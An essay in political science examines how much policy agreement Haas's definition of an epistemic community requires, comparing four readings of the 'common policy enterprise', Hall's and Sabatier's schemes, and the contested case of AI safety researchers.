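# How specific a shared policy enterprise must be for experts to count as an epistemic community

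## Haas's definition of an epistemic community

An epistemic community is a network of experts who share a body of knowledge and a commitment to applying it to public policy. Political scientists use the term to explain how specialists such as atmospheric chemists, arms control analysts and economists influence government policy, particularly on problems that cross borders. In *Introduction* (1992), the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas set out the definition that most later work has followed.

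Haas first requires members to have recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge in it. They may come from several disciplines, and they need not be natural scientists, meet formally or live in different countries. In practice, the communities he had in mind were small. Members form a community because they share four things. The scientists who worked on the ozone layer, one of the cases in the special issue, can illustrate all four.

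Members share principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act. The ozone scientists, for example, thought governments should protect people and the natural world from lasting environmental damage.

They also share causal beliefs, which are views about what produces a problem and which actions would change it. For example, chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that filters out ultraviolet light. Anyone who accepts this explanation can see why cutting emissions would help.

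Shared notions of validity are the group's own standards for judging claims in its field. Atmospheric scientists test a claim about ozone against measurements and models of the atmosphere, and Haas notes that those employed by industry stuck to their scientific conclusions despite their company's immediate economic needs. Outsiders may accept that these standards exist without being able to apply them. Haas says that a community supplies agreed knowledge, which is not necessarily true.

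The last criterion is a common policy enterprise. Haas describes it as a set of common practices associated with problems to which members apply their professional competence, presumably because they believe doing so will improve human welfare. For the ozone scientists, this meant studying the ozone layer and advising governments on how to protect it.

Members of an epistemic community may still debate intensely among themselves when new information arrives, so long as the debate refines their ideas and leads to a new consensus.

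The term "epistemic community" predates Haas. According to Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, the sociologist Burkart Holzner first used it in 1968, and Holzner and John Marx later applied it to people with a shared faith in scientific method. Cross says Haas thought this too loose, because people with that faith can still interpret the same ambiguous data differently. John Ruggie, in *International responses to technology* (1975), tied the term to Michel Foucault's "episteme", a dominant way of looking at social reality, whereas Haas wanted a name for a concrete group of individuals.

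### Why governments turn to experts

Haas used the concept of an epistemic community to address how a government works out its interests when its leaders do not understand a problem. Many theories of international relations left this question out because they assumed that states know their interests, and they explained outcomes by who had the power to pursue them.

He thought this situation was becoming more common. The number of independent countries grew from 70 around 1950 to 140 by 1975, and the total number of ministries rose from 850 to 2,500. The scientific and technical staff of the United States federal government grew from about 124,000 in 1954 to 238,000 in 1983. Governments had taken on tasks in finance, health, technology and the environment that generalists could not manage alone, and the tasks interacted in ways that even specialists found hard to follow.

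Haas explains expert influence as a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. The relevant uncertainty arises when officials can only partly estimate a policy's many consequences, or when its success depends heavily on other states' choices. Officials then need an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it. Guesses about a rival's intentions are of little use. Officials do not always realise that they need such an account, and they often seek advice only after a crisis or shock breaks old habits.

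Experts then interpret the problem. They can explain its causes, trace its links to other issues, help a government see where its interests lie, and propose policies or show that certain options would not work. Their advice reflects their wider view of the world as well as data. Cross gives the example of specialists on trade in services who persuaded governments to include services in the world trade negotiations. Before these specialists took up the subject, governments did not talk about services as part of trade.

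Some leaders consult experts to win support for a policy they have already chosen, and to have someone to share the blame if it fails. Haas accepted this, but argued that experts whom leaders bring in for political reasons can still push policy towards goals the leaders did not have in mind.

Institutionalisation makes the community's influence last. Members take posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats, where their views can become routine policy. Officials in one country may also influence those in another, so that several governments work from the same account of the problem. Cooperation that begins this way can continue even after the balance of power that first supported it has shifted.

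Haas held that policy choices remain political and that the distribution of power between states limits what expert advice can achieve. He also observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts have split into factions, governments have tended to decide on political rather than technical grounds. His account of expert influence therefore requires some agreement among the experts, but it is much less clear how much.

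### Professions, interest groups and bureaucracies

Haas uses two-by-two grids to sort the other groups that bring knowledge or convictions to policy debates. In one grid, he compares groups by whether their members share principled beliefs and whether they share causal beliefs. In the other, he compares them by whether they have an agreed knowledge base and whether their members have common interests. "Common interests" is one of several ways he describes the common policy enterprise. The table below combines the two grids.

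| Type of group | Principled beliefs | Causal beliefs | Knowledge base | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic communities | Shared | Shared | Agreed | Shared |
| Interest groups and social movements | Shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
| Disciplines and professions | Not shared | Shared | Agreed | Not shared |
| Bureaucratic coalitions | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Shared |
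| Legislators and bureaucratic agencies | Not shared | Not shared | Disputed or absent | Not shared |

Haas expected that, unlike members of an interest group, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined their causal beliefs. In the politics of whaling, cetologists, who study whales, formed the epistemic community, while the managers of the whaling industry were an economic interest group and the environmentalists a lobbying coalition. Cross similarly argues that an epistemic community's policy goals have to come from its members' expertise, and that if the goals seem to come from somewhere else, the members lose their authority with the officials they advise.

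In Haas's scheme, members of a profession share knowledge but not a commitment to the same policy goals. Economists as a whole are a profession, since they have methods in common but no single set of values about what policy should achieve. A subgroup such as the Keynesians, who favour active government management of demand, could be an epistemic community within it. A field that is too divided to qualify as a whole may therefore still contain one or more epistemic communities.

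Bureaucracies, finally, work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community may work in them, and in Haas's causal account the influential members often do, but he expected their shared beliefs to offset the influence of their careers and positions. A researcher has to check whether this holds in a given case by looking at what members wrote and said and which policies they supported.

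### How specific must the enterprise be?

Haas never settled how much agreement on policy the fourth criterion requires. Suppose two atmospheric chemists have the same values, accept the same account of ozone loss and trust the same kinds of evidence. Both want to save the ozone layer, but one favours an international ban on producing chlorofluorocarbons, while the other would ban them in spray cans and allow them in refrigerators. The two chemists have a common policy enterprise if the term means a shared aim, but not if it means a shared list of measures. Under the second reading, a group of people like them would fail the definition even though it met the other three criteria.

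How specific the shared enterprise must be affects which groups qualify as epistemic communities. Shared aims are common. Nearly all specialists in nuclear strategy want to avoid a nuclear war, including those who oppose each other on every weapon and treaty. Far fewer groups agree on a list of measures, and a dispute over a deadline might end that agreement within months. Intermediate standards are also possible, such as requiring agreement on the general kind of remedy but not on its details.

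### AI safety researchers as a disputed case

The answer matters today for AI safety researchers. Here the term means people who work professionally on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, such as a system escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. Some work in AI companies' laboratories and others in universities, independent institutes or government. The field extends beyond the West. In an account of the origins of China's AI safety institute, Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in the subject to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

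This working definition is narrower than some others. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that the field should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, which would include work on biased hiring software, for example. The same paper presents evidence that people in the AI safety community often speak and act as if the boundary lay elsewhere. The working definition also leaves out most AI researchers, because expertise in building AI is evidently not the same as expertise in AI safety. In the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 63% of the AI experts surveyed were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources or staying switched on. 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work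 people cannot easily check.

The dispute over whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community begins with Haas's requirement of recognised expertise. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a close-knit field whose researchers often publish on web forums or as preprints, without peer review. It also reports that many of the field's organisations depend on donors tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts AI among the gravest risks to humanity. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics had dismissed the field as "very fringe". Researchers reply that peer review is too slow for a subject that changes by the month. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to the criticism by proposing a code of conduct, including requirements for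 transparent verification, to counter the community's reliance on trust and reputation.

These weaknesses do not disqualify the group under Haas's definition. He thought experts could gain access to policy through their reputation with "elite decision makers" as well as with society at large, and some AI safety researchers are clearly well regarded by such decision makers. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Academic interest is growing too. Transformer reports that applications to one training programme for safety researchers rose about twentyfold in three years.

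Scholars who have applied the concept to AI have reached different answers, partly because they define it differently. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) calls the field one coherent epistemic community, but it defines the term by shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It doesn't mention a policy enterprise, so its conclusion doesn't address Haas's fourth criterion. *Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a thesis on the United States and China, finds that the AI safety community had many of the attributes of an epistemic community but failed to gain lasting influence, which it attributes to competition between the two powers. *The global governance of … what exactly?* (Schopmans, 2026) argues that several epistemic communities in AI have competed over what the technology is, what problems it causes and how to govern it.

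Doubts about the policy enterprise itself go back at least to 2024. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, thought that shared concerns held the community together, but left open whether it would ever settle on a specific agenda. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reported on interviews with 17 AI safety experts and found them more split on important questions than an outsider might expect. The division most relevant to Haas's fourth criterion is over what to do about the most capable systems. Researchers all want to avoid a catastrophe, but some would halt the development of these systems, some would let it continue only while certain safety conditions are met, and others would keep one country or alliance in the lead.

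## What Haas's text says about the shared policy enterprise

Haas uses the term "policy enterprise" about half a dozen times in his 35-page *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), but formally defines it only once. Elsewhere he explains it in passing or simply uses it. Depending on the passage, his wording suggests that members need to share as little as a field of work or as much as a list of measures.

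### The formal definition

Haas defines the enterprise as "a set of common practices associated with a set of problems". The criterion's name includes the word "policy", but his definition does not mention policies, governments or measures. He introduces the hope of improving human welfare with "presumably", so it is his guess about members' motives and does not seem to be a further condition.

Taken literally, the definition means that members share an enterprise if they do the same kind of professional work on the same problem, whether or not they back the same policy. On this practice reading, the ozone scientists would qualify because they measured and modelled the ozone layer and briefed governments about it. They would still qualify if each had recommended a different policy.

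The practice reading has a precedent in earlier uses of the term. Holzner and Marx, quoted in Demortain (2017), defined epistemic communities as "knowledge-oriented work communities" with common criteria for producing and applying knowledge. Haas found their usage too loose, so their wording is weak evidence of what he meant.

Haas places the links between "possible policy actions and desired outcomes" under causal beliefs, the second criterion. Members who share causal beliefs therefore more or less agree on what each policy would do, but they may still choose different ones. Two chemists could both accept that a ban on producing chlorofluorocarbons would save more ozone than a ban on using them in spray cans, and one could still prefer the smaller ban because it costs less. Shared values reduce such disagreement but don't eliminate it, since people who believe in protecting nature can differ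 on how much to spend on it. The fourth criterion could cover this choice between policies or only the work of studying them and giving advice.

In a footnote to the definition, Haas lists phrases that came up while he and his colleagues were preparing the special issue but that he left out of the definition. One is that members have "a policy project" that draws on their shared values and causal beliefs. A project sounds more definite than a set of practices because it has an intended result. Haas may have left the phrase out because it was too narrow, but he says he lists these phrases to evoke further notions associated with epistemic communities, which suggests he hadn't rejected them. The same footnote includes a shared commitment to producing and applying knowledge, which fits the practice reading well. The footnote therefore doesn't help much in choosing between the two readings.

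### Common interests

When Haas compares epistemic communities with other groups, he puts "common interests" in brackets after "common policy enterprise", as if the two meant the same thing. Two pages later he writes that members' shared interests rest on "cosmopolitan beliefs of promoting collective betterment". If the enterprise is an interest of this kind, a very general goal would satisfy the criterion, which supports the aim reading, under which a shared aim is enough. On that reading, the two chemists who disagree about refrigerators would qualify, and so would a colleague who opposed all regulation and wanted to wait for industry to invent substitutes.

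Two later remarks in the article also support a loose requirement. Haas describes the four criteria as aspects of a worldview that members share, and he says the ideas they pass on to governments reflect "a particular political vision". A worldview or vision can easily include an aim, and perhaps a general approach, but it would not normally include the date of a production ban.

Cross seems to understand the criterion similarly. She restates the definition as networks of experts who persuade others of their shared causal beliefs and policy goals, and she lists communities of practice, whose members rely on shared practices, as a different kind of group. On her account, common work would not be enough to make an epistemic community. But this classification is her own, and Haas's formal definition uses the word "practices", which she reserves for the other group.

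The aim reading has its own textual problem. The first criterion already requires shared values, so an enterprise that adds only a wish to make people better off adds nothing. Haas also writes that epistemic communities apply their causal knowledge to a policy enterprise "subject to their normative objectives", and an enterprise that is subject to the members' objectives can hardly be the same thing as those objectives. A defender of the aim reading could reply that the principled beliefs in the first criterion are general, such as the belief that governments should protect nature, whereas an aim is a particular outcome, such as an intact ozone layer. This distinction would give the fourth criterion only a little content.

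Haas's grid, which sorts groups by knowledge and interests, also fits the practice reading poorly. In the grid, interest groups, social movements and bureaucratic coalitions have common interests, but disciplines and professions do not. Yet doctors, engineers and accountants each have common practices associated with a set of problems. If the enterprise required only common practices, professions should have it too. The grid fits the instrument reading, the strictest of the four, no better. Members of a social movement often want quite different laws, and officials can have a common interest in a larger budget without agreeing on how to spend it.

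### The Keynesians and their projects

The best evidence for a strict requirement is in Haas's remarks on economists. He says members of a subgroup such as the Keynesians may contribute systematically to "a concrete set of projects" informed by their views. The word "concrete" suggests policies that an observer could list. On the instrument reading, members must back the same concrete instruments, such as a particular ban or tax, so the two chemists would not belong to the same community.

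Haas uses similar language in other passages. He says that collaboration between people in different countries who have "common policy agendas" but no material interests binding them together would strongly suggest an epistemic community. He refers to such communities' policy preferences and preferred outcomes. He also expects them to propose specific policies, and reports that the experts on whaling and ozone identified such policies for governments to adopt.

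None of this makes agreement on instruments a condition of membership. People can contribute to a set of projects without each supporting every project in it. The Keynesians are a poor example of agreement on instruments, because in a recession one might want the government to build roads and another might want it to cut taxes, and economists would recognise both as Keynesians. Haas mentions experts' work on specific policies for whaling and ozone as something they did in addition to framing the issue. He does not say this in that passage about the experts on trade in services or nuclear arms control, although he counts both groups as epistemic communities.

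Haas also accepts that a community may do much less than recommend a measure, such as working out the details of a policy that leaders have already chosen or ruling out some options. A group that rules out three of five options has influenced policy even if its members disagree about the other two.

### Shared aversions

Haas thought that shared aversions, as well as shared interests, hold a community together. Members are reluctant to deal with "policy agendas outside their common policy enterprise", and they avoid policies based on explanations they do not accept.

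If some agendas are outside the enterprise, it must have a boundary. A shared aim hardly provides one, since people can propose almost anything in the name of saving the ozone layer. A shared approach does provide one, because experts who want governments to limit emissions would probably refuse to work on a plan to let the ozone layer thin and hand out sunscreen. They could still argue about which emissions to limit first, and by how much. On this approach reading, members must share an approach, meaning the general kind of means they favour, and its near-term direction, which here would be towards tighter controls on emissions.

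Haas never states the approach reading, so it is an inference. The passage on aversions is also consistent with the practice reading, because the boundary could be one of subject matter. He may have meant only that ozone scientists, for example, do not want to work on farm subsidies. He gives no example that would show which reading is right.

The table shows how to classify the atmospheric chemists in the example under each reading, assuming they all work on ozone loss and meet the other three criteria.

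| Reading | What members must share | Closest wording in Haas | Two chemists who differ over refrigerators | A colleague who opposes regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Professional work on the problem | "common practices" | Qualify | Qualifies |
| Aim | The outcome they seek | "common interests" | Qualify | Qualifies |
| Approach | The general kind of means and its near-term direction | Aversion to outside agendas | Qualify | Does not qualify |
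| Instrument | The same concrete measures | "a concrete set of projects" | Do not qualify | Does not qualify |

The practice and aim readings lead to the same result here but differ in other cases. For example, a chemist who wants to save the ozone layer but works only on paint shares the aim without taking part in the work.

### Room for disagreement

Haas says that members may have intense debates among themselves, but the consensus that these debates lead to is about "the knowledge base". His remark therefore covers a dispute over how fast chlorine destroys ozone, but it does not clearly cover a policy dispute, such as whether to exempt refrigerators, between people who accept all the same chemistry.

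Haas may have left policy disputes out because he assumed that agreed knowledge and shared values would normally settle them. This would match his expectation that members stop giving advice when their causal beliefs fail. He may equally have thought that policy disputes did not affect membership. Either way, the passage is a problem for the instrument reading, because experts are unlikely to back an identical list of measures while they are still arguing intensely about the facts on which those measures depend.

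### Two accounts of what sets a community apart

Haas gives two accounts of how epistemic communities differ from other groups, and only the first counts the shared policy enterprise among the distinguishing features. He gives that account when he introduces the grids. On the last page of the article, in his advice on research methods, he says that members of "any knowledge-based group" may share tests of validity and a policy enterprise, and that members of an epistemic community share principled and causal beliefs "in addition."

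Haas presents the later statement as a point he has already made, but it does not match the grids. His examples of knowledge-based groups are disciplines, professions and coalitions of bureaucrats. In the grids, disciplines and professions lack common interests, his gloss for the enterprise, but on the last page they may have an enterprise. They also have shared causal beliefs in the grids, while on the last page such beliefs are part of what makes an epistemic community special. Bureaucratic coalitions are among the groups in the grids whose knowledge base is disputed or absent, so it is odd that he later counts them as knowledge-based.

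Haas's two statements about the enterprise can be reconciled, though they still differ in emphasis. He says that other groups "may" share one, so an enterprise could be necessary for an epistemic community without being unique to it. If whole professions can have a policy enterprise, it is probably something fairly ordinary, such as work on a common problem or a general aim, because few professions back a single list of measures.

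Haas's practical advice also puts little emphasis on the enterprise. He tells researchers to identify a community's members, establish their principled and causal beliefs, trace their activities and show their influence on officials. He includes no step for measuring how far members agree on policy. To separate members from non-members, he suggests checking whether the key variables and equations in their models agree. He writes in another footnote that the bond between members is their faith in particular forms of knowledge or specific truths.

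Several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with an epistemic community of ecologists who wanted to control pollution in the Mediterranean. Haas says these scientists shared some of the community's causal beliefs and policy concerns, but he treats them as outsiders because they did not share all of its normative and causal beliefs. Sharing policy concerns was therefore not enough for membership. The case does not show whether an ecologist who held all of those beliefs but opposed the community's policies would have counted as a member.

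### The conclusion with Adler and other writings

Haas wrote the conclusion to the special issue with Emanuel Adler, a political scientist who also contributed its article on nuclear arms control. In the Spanish translation, *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (Adler and Haas 2009), they argue that anyone who knows which epistemic community has prevailed can deduce the policy options that governments are likely to consider. This would not work if members shared only an aim, because a group that wants to prevent nuclear war might propose either disarmament or more missiles. But Adler and Haas write of options in the plural, so a recognisable shared approach would be enough.

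They add that the contributors took care to specify each community's beliefs independently of its actions and before it became involved in policy. A researcher who follows this rule cannot define a community by the measures its members ended up supporting.

The conclusion also makes it less certain what Haas means by "practices", the word on which the practice reading depends. According to the abstract of the English original, *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), international cooperation may depend on how far states use their power "on behalf of practices" that epistemic communities helped to create. These practices are things that states do. Adler and Haas describe arms control as a practice of government, like diplomacy, and they distinguish learning new practices, which are means, from learning new goals. If Haas used the word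 in this sense in his definition, the "common practices" would be ways of handling a problem that members want governments to adopt, and the definition would support the approach reading. The more natural interpretation is still that the practices in the definition are the members' own.

Adler and Haas treat consensus as a matter of degree. The more consensus a community has, the longer its influence tends to last. A community that loses its consensus loses authority with policymakers and may split. The whale scientists split after new models for estimating sustainable catches worsened the tensions among them. Their dispute was at least partly about knowledge, so it is not a clear example of a community breaking up over policy alone.

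Adler and Haas's remarks on what makes communities succeed also support different readings. They think that a community whose ideas are integrative and fairly rudimentary may do better than others, because politicians can build larger coalitions around such ideas. On this view, a detailed list of instruments would be a handicap. But they also find that communities more often supplied the details of regulations than set the broad range of policies. The communities in the special issue usually had fewer than 35 members, few enough that they could plausibly agree on details.

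Adler evidently regarded the amount of agreement required as an open question. In the abstract of *The emergence of cooperation*, his article in the special issue, Adler (1992) describes the arms control community as an aggregation of several factions with common ground against their rivals. He says the case sheds light on "how much coherence an epistemic community requires". If the formal definition had already settled this question, the case would have shed little light on it.

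In an earlier book on pollution control, *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990), Haas wrote that an epistemic community faced with anomalous data would "retract their advice or suspend judgement". This implies that members have some common advice to retract, which fits the aim reading poorly if members share only an aim. It also leaves open how detailed that advice must be.

Haas also does not appear to have added a standard later. *Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop 2011), a survey of the field, still takes the four criteria word for word from his 1992 article. The only later work by Haas that it draws on makes a different point, that policymaking without such experts would follow more conventional paths.

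### Dunlop's complaint about the four criteria

The political scientist Claire Dunlop had noticed a more general gap in the framework a decade before that survey. In the advocacy coalition framework, a rival theory of policy change, the sociologist and political scientist Paul Sabatier had identified a "deep core" of beliefs within each coalition. Dunlop complained in *Epistemic Communities: A Reply to Toke* (2000) that Haas does not single out any of his four criteria in this way. A researcher therefore cannot tell which criterion matters most, or what to conclude about a group that meets some more fully than others.

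Dunlop thought that causal beliefs and notions of validity seemed to have "first-among-equals" status. Without them, she argued, a community could no longer advise governments with authority. Haas's text only partly supports this ranking. On the last page of his article, he says that any knowledge-based group may share tests of validity, and that an epistemic community adds principled and causal beliefs. Causal beliefs are the only criterion on both his list and hers, and the policy enterprise is on neither.

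Yet Dunlop did think the enterprise was important. She drew on James Sebenius, a negotiation specialist, who argued in a commentary in the special issue that experts gain influence by bargaining. They begin as a "natural coalition" of people who share the same beliefs and must find allies to turn it into a "winning coalition". The policy project is central at this stage because it is what allies join. Dunlop suggested that a community's readiness to build coalitions would depend on whether its policy project could change without disturbing its core beliefs. This assumes that members can revise what they recommend and remain the same community, which is hard to reconcile with the instrument reading unless they all revise it together. She proposed using case studies to test how much each criterion matters under particular conditions, such as political uncertainty or hostile media attention.

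In her later survey, Dunlop sorted the criteria into means and ends. She treated values, causal beliefs and tests of validity as the knowledge that informs policy, and the common policy enterprise as the objectives that this knowledge serves. This is close to the aim reading, although an objective could also be as specific as a treaty. Her inclusion of values among the means is hard to reconcile with Haas's statement that the enterprise is subject to members' normative objectives.

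Later research has done little to settle how specific the enterprise must be, partly because few scholars have applied all four criteria. Dunlop counted 638 articles, chapters and books that cited Haas's introduction, but found that they rarely used the criteria to identify a community. More often, they used "epistemic community" loosely for any group of experts who give policy advice.

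## Levels of policy agreement, from a shared aim to exact terms

The members of a town's road safety committee may all want fewer road deaths and still argue for a year about one speed camera. Whether they agree on policy depends on how specific the question is. Policy agreement can be divided into five levels: the aim, the approach, the programme, the instrument and the setting.

### Five levels in road safety

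The aim is the outcome people seek, such as fewer deaths and serious injuries on the town's roads. Almost nobody opposes this, so an observer can infer very little from it about what the committee will do.

An approach is the general kind of means they choose. One member may want to slow traffic down, while another would rather train drivers better and punish reckless ones. A town can do both, but its budget is limited, and the two members will usually propose different measures.

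A programme sets out which measures to take, in what order and under what conditions. For example, the members who want slower traffic might propose lowering speed limits this year, adding cameras on streets where drivers ignore the new limit, and narrowing those streets only if the cameras fail. Another member might support all three measures but want to start by narrowing the streets, because she thinks drivers ignore signs. She shares her colleagues' approach but has a different programme.

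Each of those measures is an instrument. An instrument's setting is its exact terms, such as a speed limit of 30 kilometres per hour instead of 40, starting in January.

These levels depend on the problem. Slower traffic is an approach for someone trying to prevent deaths, but it is the aim for an engineer hired to design speed bumps. Anyone comparing experts' views therefore has to specify the problem first. The setting can also determine what an instrument does. A speed limit of 90 on a residential street would slow nobody down, so two people who both support "a speed limit" may agree on little more than the wording.

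Haas's fourth criterion requires experts to agree on an aim, an approach or an instrument, depending on the reading. There is no programme reading, although the main dispute among AI safety researchers is between programmes, such as pausing development, scaling under conditions and keeping a national lead.

### Hall's and Sabatier's schemes

Political scientists had already sorted policies in similar ways for other purposes. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall 1993), a study of British economic policy from 1970 to 1989, distinguished a policy's overarching goals, its instruments and the precise settings of those instruments. If the goal is to relieve the financial problems of the elderly, the instrument might be an old-age pension, and the setting would be the level of benefits.

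Hall used these categories to explain how policy changes. In a first-order change, a government adjusts only the settings, as British governments did in most annual budgets. In a second-order change, it also replaces the instruments, as Britain did in 1976 when it introduced cash limits on public spending. A third-order change alters the goals as well. Hall's example is Britain's move from Keynesian economics to monetarism, which put control of the money supply at the centre of policy.

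Hall wrote of a "hierarchy of goals", and experts can share the same goals but rank them differently. Keynesians and monetarists, for example, both wanted low unemployment and low inflation but disagreed about which should come first.

Hall's closest category to an approach is the policy paradigm, a framework of ideas that policymakers use to define the problem, set goals and choose the kind of instruments. He argued that supporters of rival paradigms often cannot agree on a common body of data that would settle their dispute, because each side has its own account of how the world works. If he was right, experts who disagree about the approach will often disagree about causes and evidence too. Such a group would fail Haas's other criteria, whether or not it shared a policy enterprise. A dispute about a setting, such as the level of a pension, does not imply disagreement about causes or evidence.

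A later review, *Ideas and Policy Change*, questioned whether Hall's three orders of change involve different processes. It compared budget changes at three levels of aggregation and found similar statistical patterns at each, which suggests that a single process may produce them all. This is a problem for Hall's theory of change, but his categories can still describe what people agree about.

Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework classifies beliefs rather than policies. An advocacy coalition consists of people from public and private organisations who share basic beliefs and try to get governments to act on them. In *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, Sabatier (1991) distinguished a coalition's core beliefs, such as how much governments should leave to the market, from the secondary aspects of its belief system.

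Researchers who use the framework commonly divide the core in two. *New issues on the agenda* (Ingold, Wiget and colleagues, 2023) describes the deep core as a person's general worldview and the policy core as that worldview applied to one field. Secondary aspects include policy measures and ways of monitoring them. For example, someone who believes in free markets (deep core) will probably want climate policy to respect market principles (policy core), and will therefore prefer voluntary measures to direct orders (secondary aspects).

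The table shows roughly how the schemes correspond.

| Level | Road safety example | Hall | Sabatier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Fewer deaths and serious injuries | Overarching goals | Policy core |
| Approach | Slower traffic | Part of the policy paradigm | Policy core or secondary aspects |
| Programme | Lower limits, then cameras, then narrower streets if cameras fail | No separate category | Mostly secondary aspects |
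| Instrument | A lower speed limit | Instruments | Secondary aspects |
| Setting | 30 kilometres per hour | Settings | Secondary aspects |

The deep core has no row because it is broader than any aim. It is closer to Haas's principled beliefs.

Sabatier expected coalitions to form around core beliefs, which he thought would stay fairly stable for a decade or more. He expected members to change their minds mostly about secondary aspects. In American air pollution policy, for example, specialists argued about whether the national standard for ground-level ozone should be 0.10 or 0.08 parts per million. On Sabatier's account, people can revise their views on such a question and remain in the same coalition.

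If epistemic communities hold together as coalitions do, the instrument reading requires agreement on the matters where members are most likely to change their minds. But the comparison is imperfect, because coalitions can include officials, journalists and interest group leaders, and so may agree on less than a small group of specialists would.

### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

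Surveys usually ask about each level separately, so agreement can rise as the questions move from the aim to the exact setting. A doctor who wants fewer deaths, a resident who wants to sleep at night and a campaigner who wants more people to cycle can all support a speed limit of 30, despite their different aims. Agreement cannot rise in this way if each level includes the ones above it, because an expert then counts as agreeing on an instrument only if she also shares the aim and the approach.

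Ingold and colleagues found something similar when they surveyed organisations involved in four new policy issues in Switzerland. They grouped the organisations once by core beliefs and once by the measures they preferred. On fracking for oil and gas in the canton of Neuchâtel, six green and left-wing organisations formed one group by core beliefs, and the other 16 formed a second. By preferred measures, four organisations that opposed a ban on fracking formed one group, and the other 18, including all six green and left-wing organisations, favoured a range of restrictions. Twelve organisations therefore shared the green and left-wing organisations' position on measures but not their core beliefs.

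The two groupings matched even less well on food waste and antibiotic resistance, the two issues that had not been absorbed into an established policy field. People may need time to work out which measures follow from their beliefs. But these findings come from a draft conference paper, and its researchers had not yet tested whether each organisation's preferred measures fitted its core beliefs. Most of the organisations were political parties, companies, agencies and campaign groups, so the results may not apply to experts.

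The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) called agreements of this kind "incompletely theorized." He observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For instance, two judges might both rule that a city must allow a march, although one values free speech because it helps voters and the other because it respects the speaker. Sunstein thought such agreements help keep a society stable and let people with different convictions show each other respect.

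People can also agree only at an abstract level. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives the examples of freedom of speech and equality under the law. People can write these phrases into a constitution while disagreeing about what they require in a particular case. Experts who share only an aim have this kind of agreement.

Agreement on a measure is therefore weak evidence of an epistemic community. Haas required members to share values and causal beliefs, and the doctor, the resident and the campaigner need not share either. They form a coalition in favour of a speed limit, and it would probably break up once the town adopted the limit. Even under the instrument reading, a researcher would have to check members' reasons as well as their votes.

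### Stix and Maas on AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement to scholars of AI policy. They described a loose split between those concerned with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those concerned with the more uncertain dangers of future systems. They proposed that the two groups set aside this disagreement and work together on selected policies. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when a dispute looks hard to resolve and a practical problem is urgent.

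They suggested four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection of public debate from disinformation, and protection of citizens from manipulation and opaque control. In each area, the two groups could want similar policies for different reasons. On publication, for example, one group might worry about criminals exploiting a new technique, and the other about the eventual open development of very advanced systems.

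Stix and Maas assumed that a community has much more influence if it presents a united front. They supported this with historical cases. One was a public quarrel over nanotechnology in 2003, which they thought had lost the field a chance to engage politicians. Another was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. A handful of cases cannot show how often unity increases a community's influence.

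They also warned that policymakers may treat a divided community as a series of interest groups instead of an epistemic community with a "multi-faceted but coherent agenda". They thought a joint agenda would let the two groups present themselves to policymakers as one epistemic community. This use of the term is looser than Haas's, because the groups could present the agenda together while disagreeing about which harms matter and what causes them.

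Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement that leaves out the reasons for a policy is brittle, because nobody knows which future question will break it. It is also a stopgap, and if the two groups settle on one policy too early, they may cut short a discussion that would have led both to a better one. They thought the worst outcome would be an agreement on a vague principle, for example that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which would discourage open argument without producing any policy. They preferred something like a certification scheme with named safety tests. By that standard their own four areas are only a start, since "rules on military AI" could cover anything from a ban on autonomous weapons to a reporting requirement.

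### Ten experts and four votes

The level of agreement a researcher finds can depend heavily on what she asks and whom she counts. Suppose, in a hypothetical group of ten AI safety experts, four favour a pause, three favour conditional scaling, and three favour a national lead. They vote on one aim, avoiding an AI catastrophe, and on three instruments. A testing rule would make developers test each new system for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A conditional halt would make them stop training more capable systems if a system failed a safety test. An immediate ban would make them stop such training now.

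| Proposal (invented votes) | Pause (4 experts) | Conditional scaling (3) | National lead (3) | Total in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an AI catastrophe | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Testing rule | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Conditional halt | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Immediate ban | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If agreement means 80 per cent support, a proposal needs eight of the ten votes. The aim and the testing rule pass, while the conditional halt and the ban fail. If a simple majority is enough, a proposal needs only six votes, and the conditional halt passes too. Whether the group agrees on the conditional halt therefore depends on the threshold, but under either threshold it agrees on the testing rule and not on the ban.

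The result also depends on who counts as an expert. A researcher might leave out the three people in the national lead faction because she considers them security strategists, or she might keep them and add two more experts who share the aim but oppose all three instruments.

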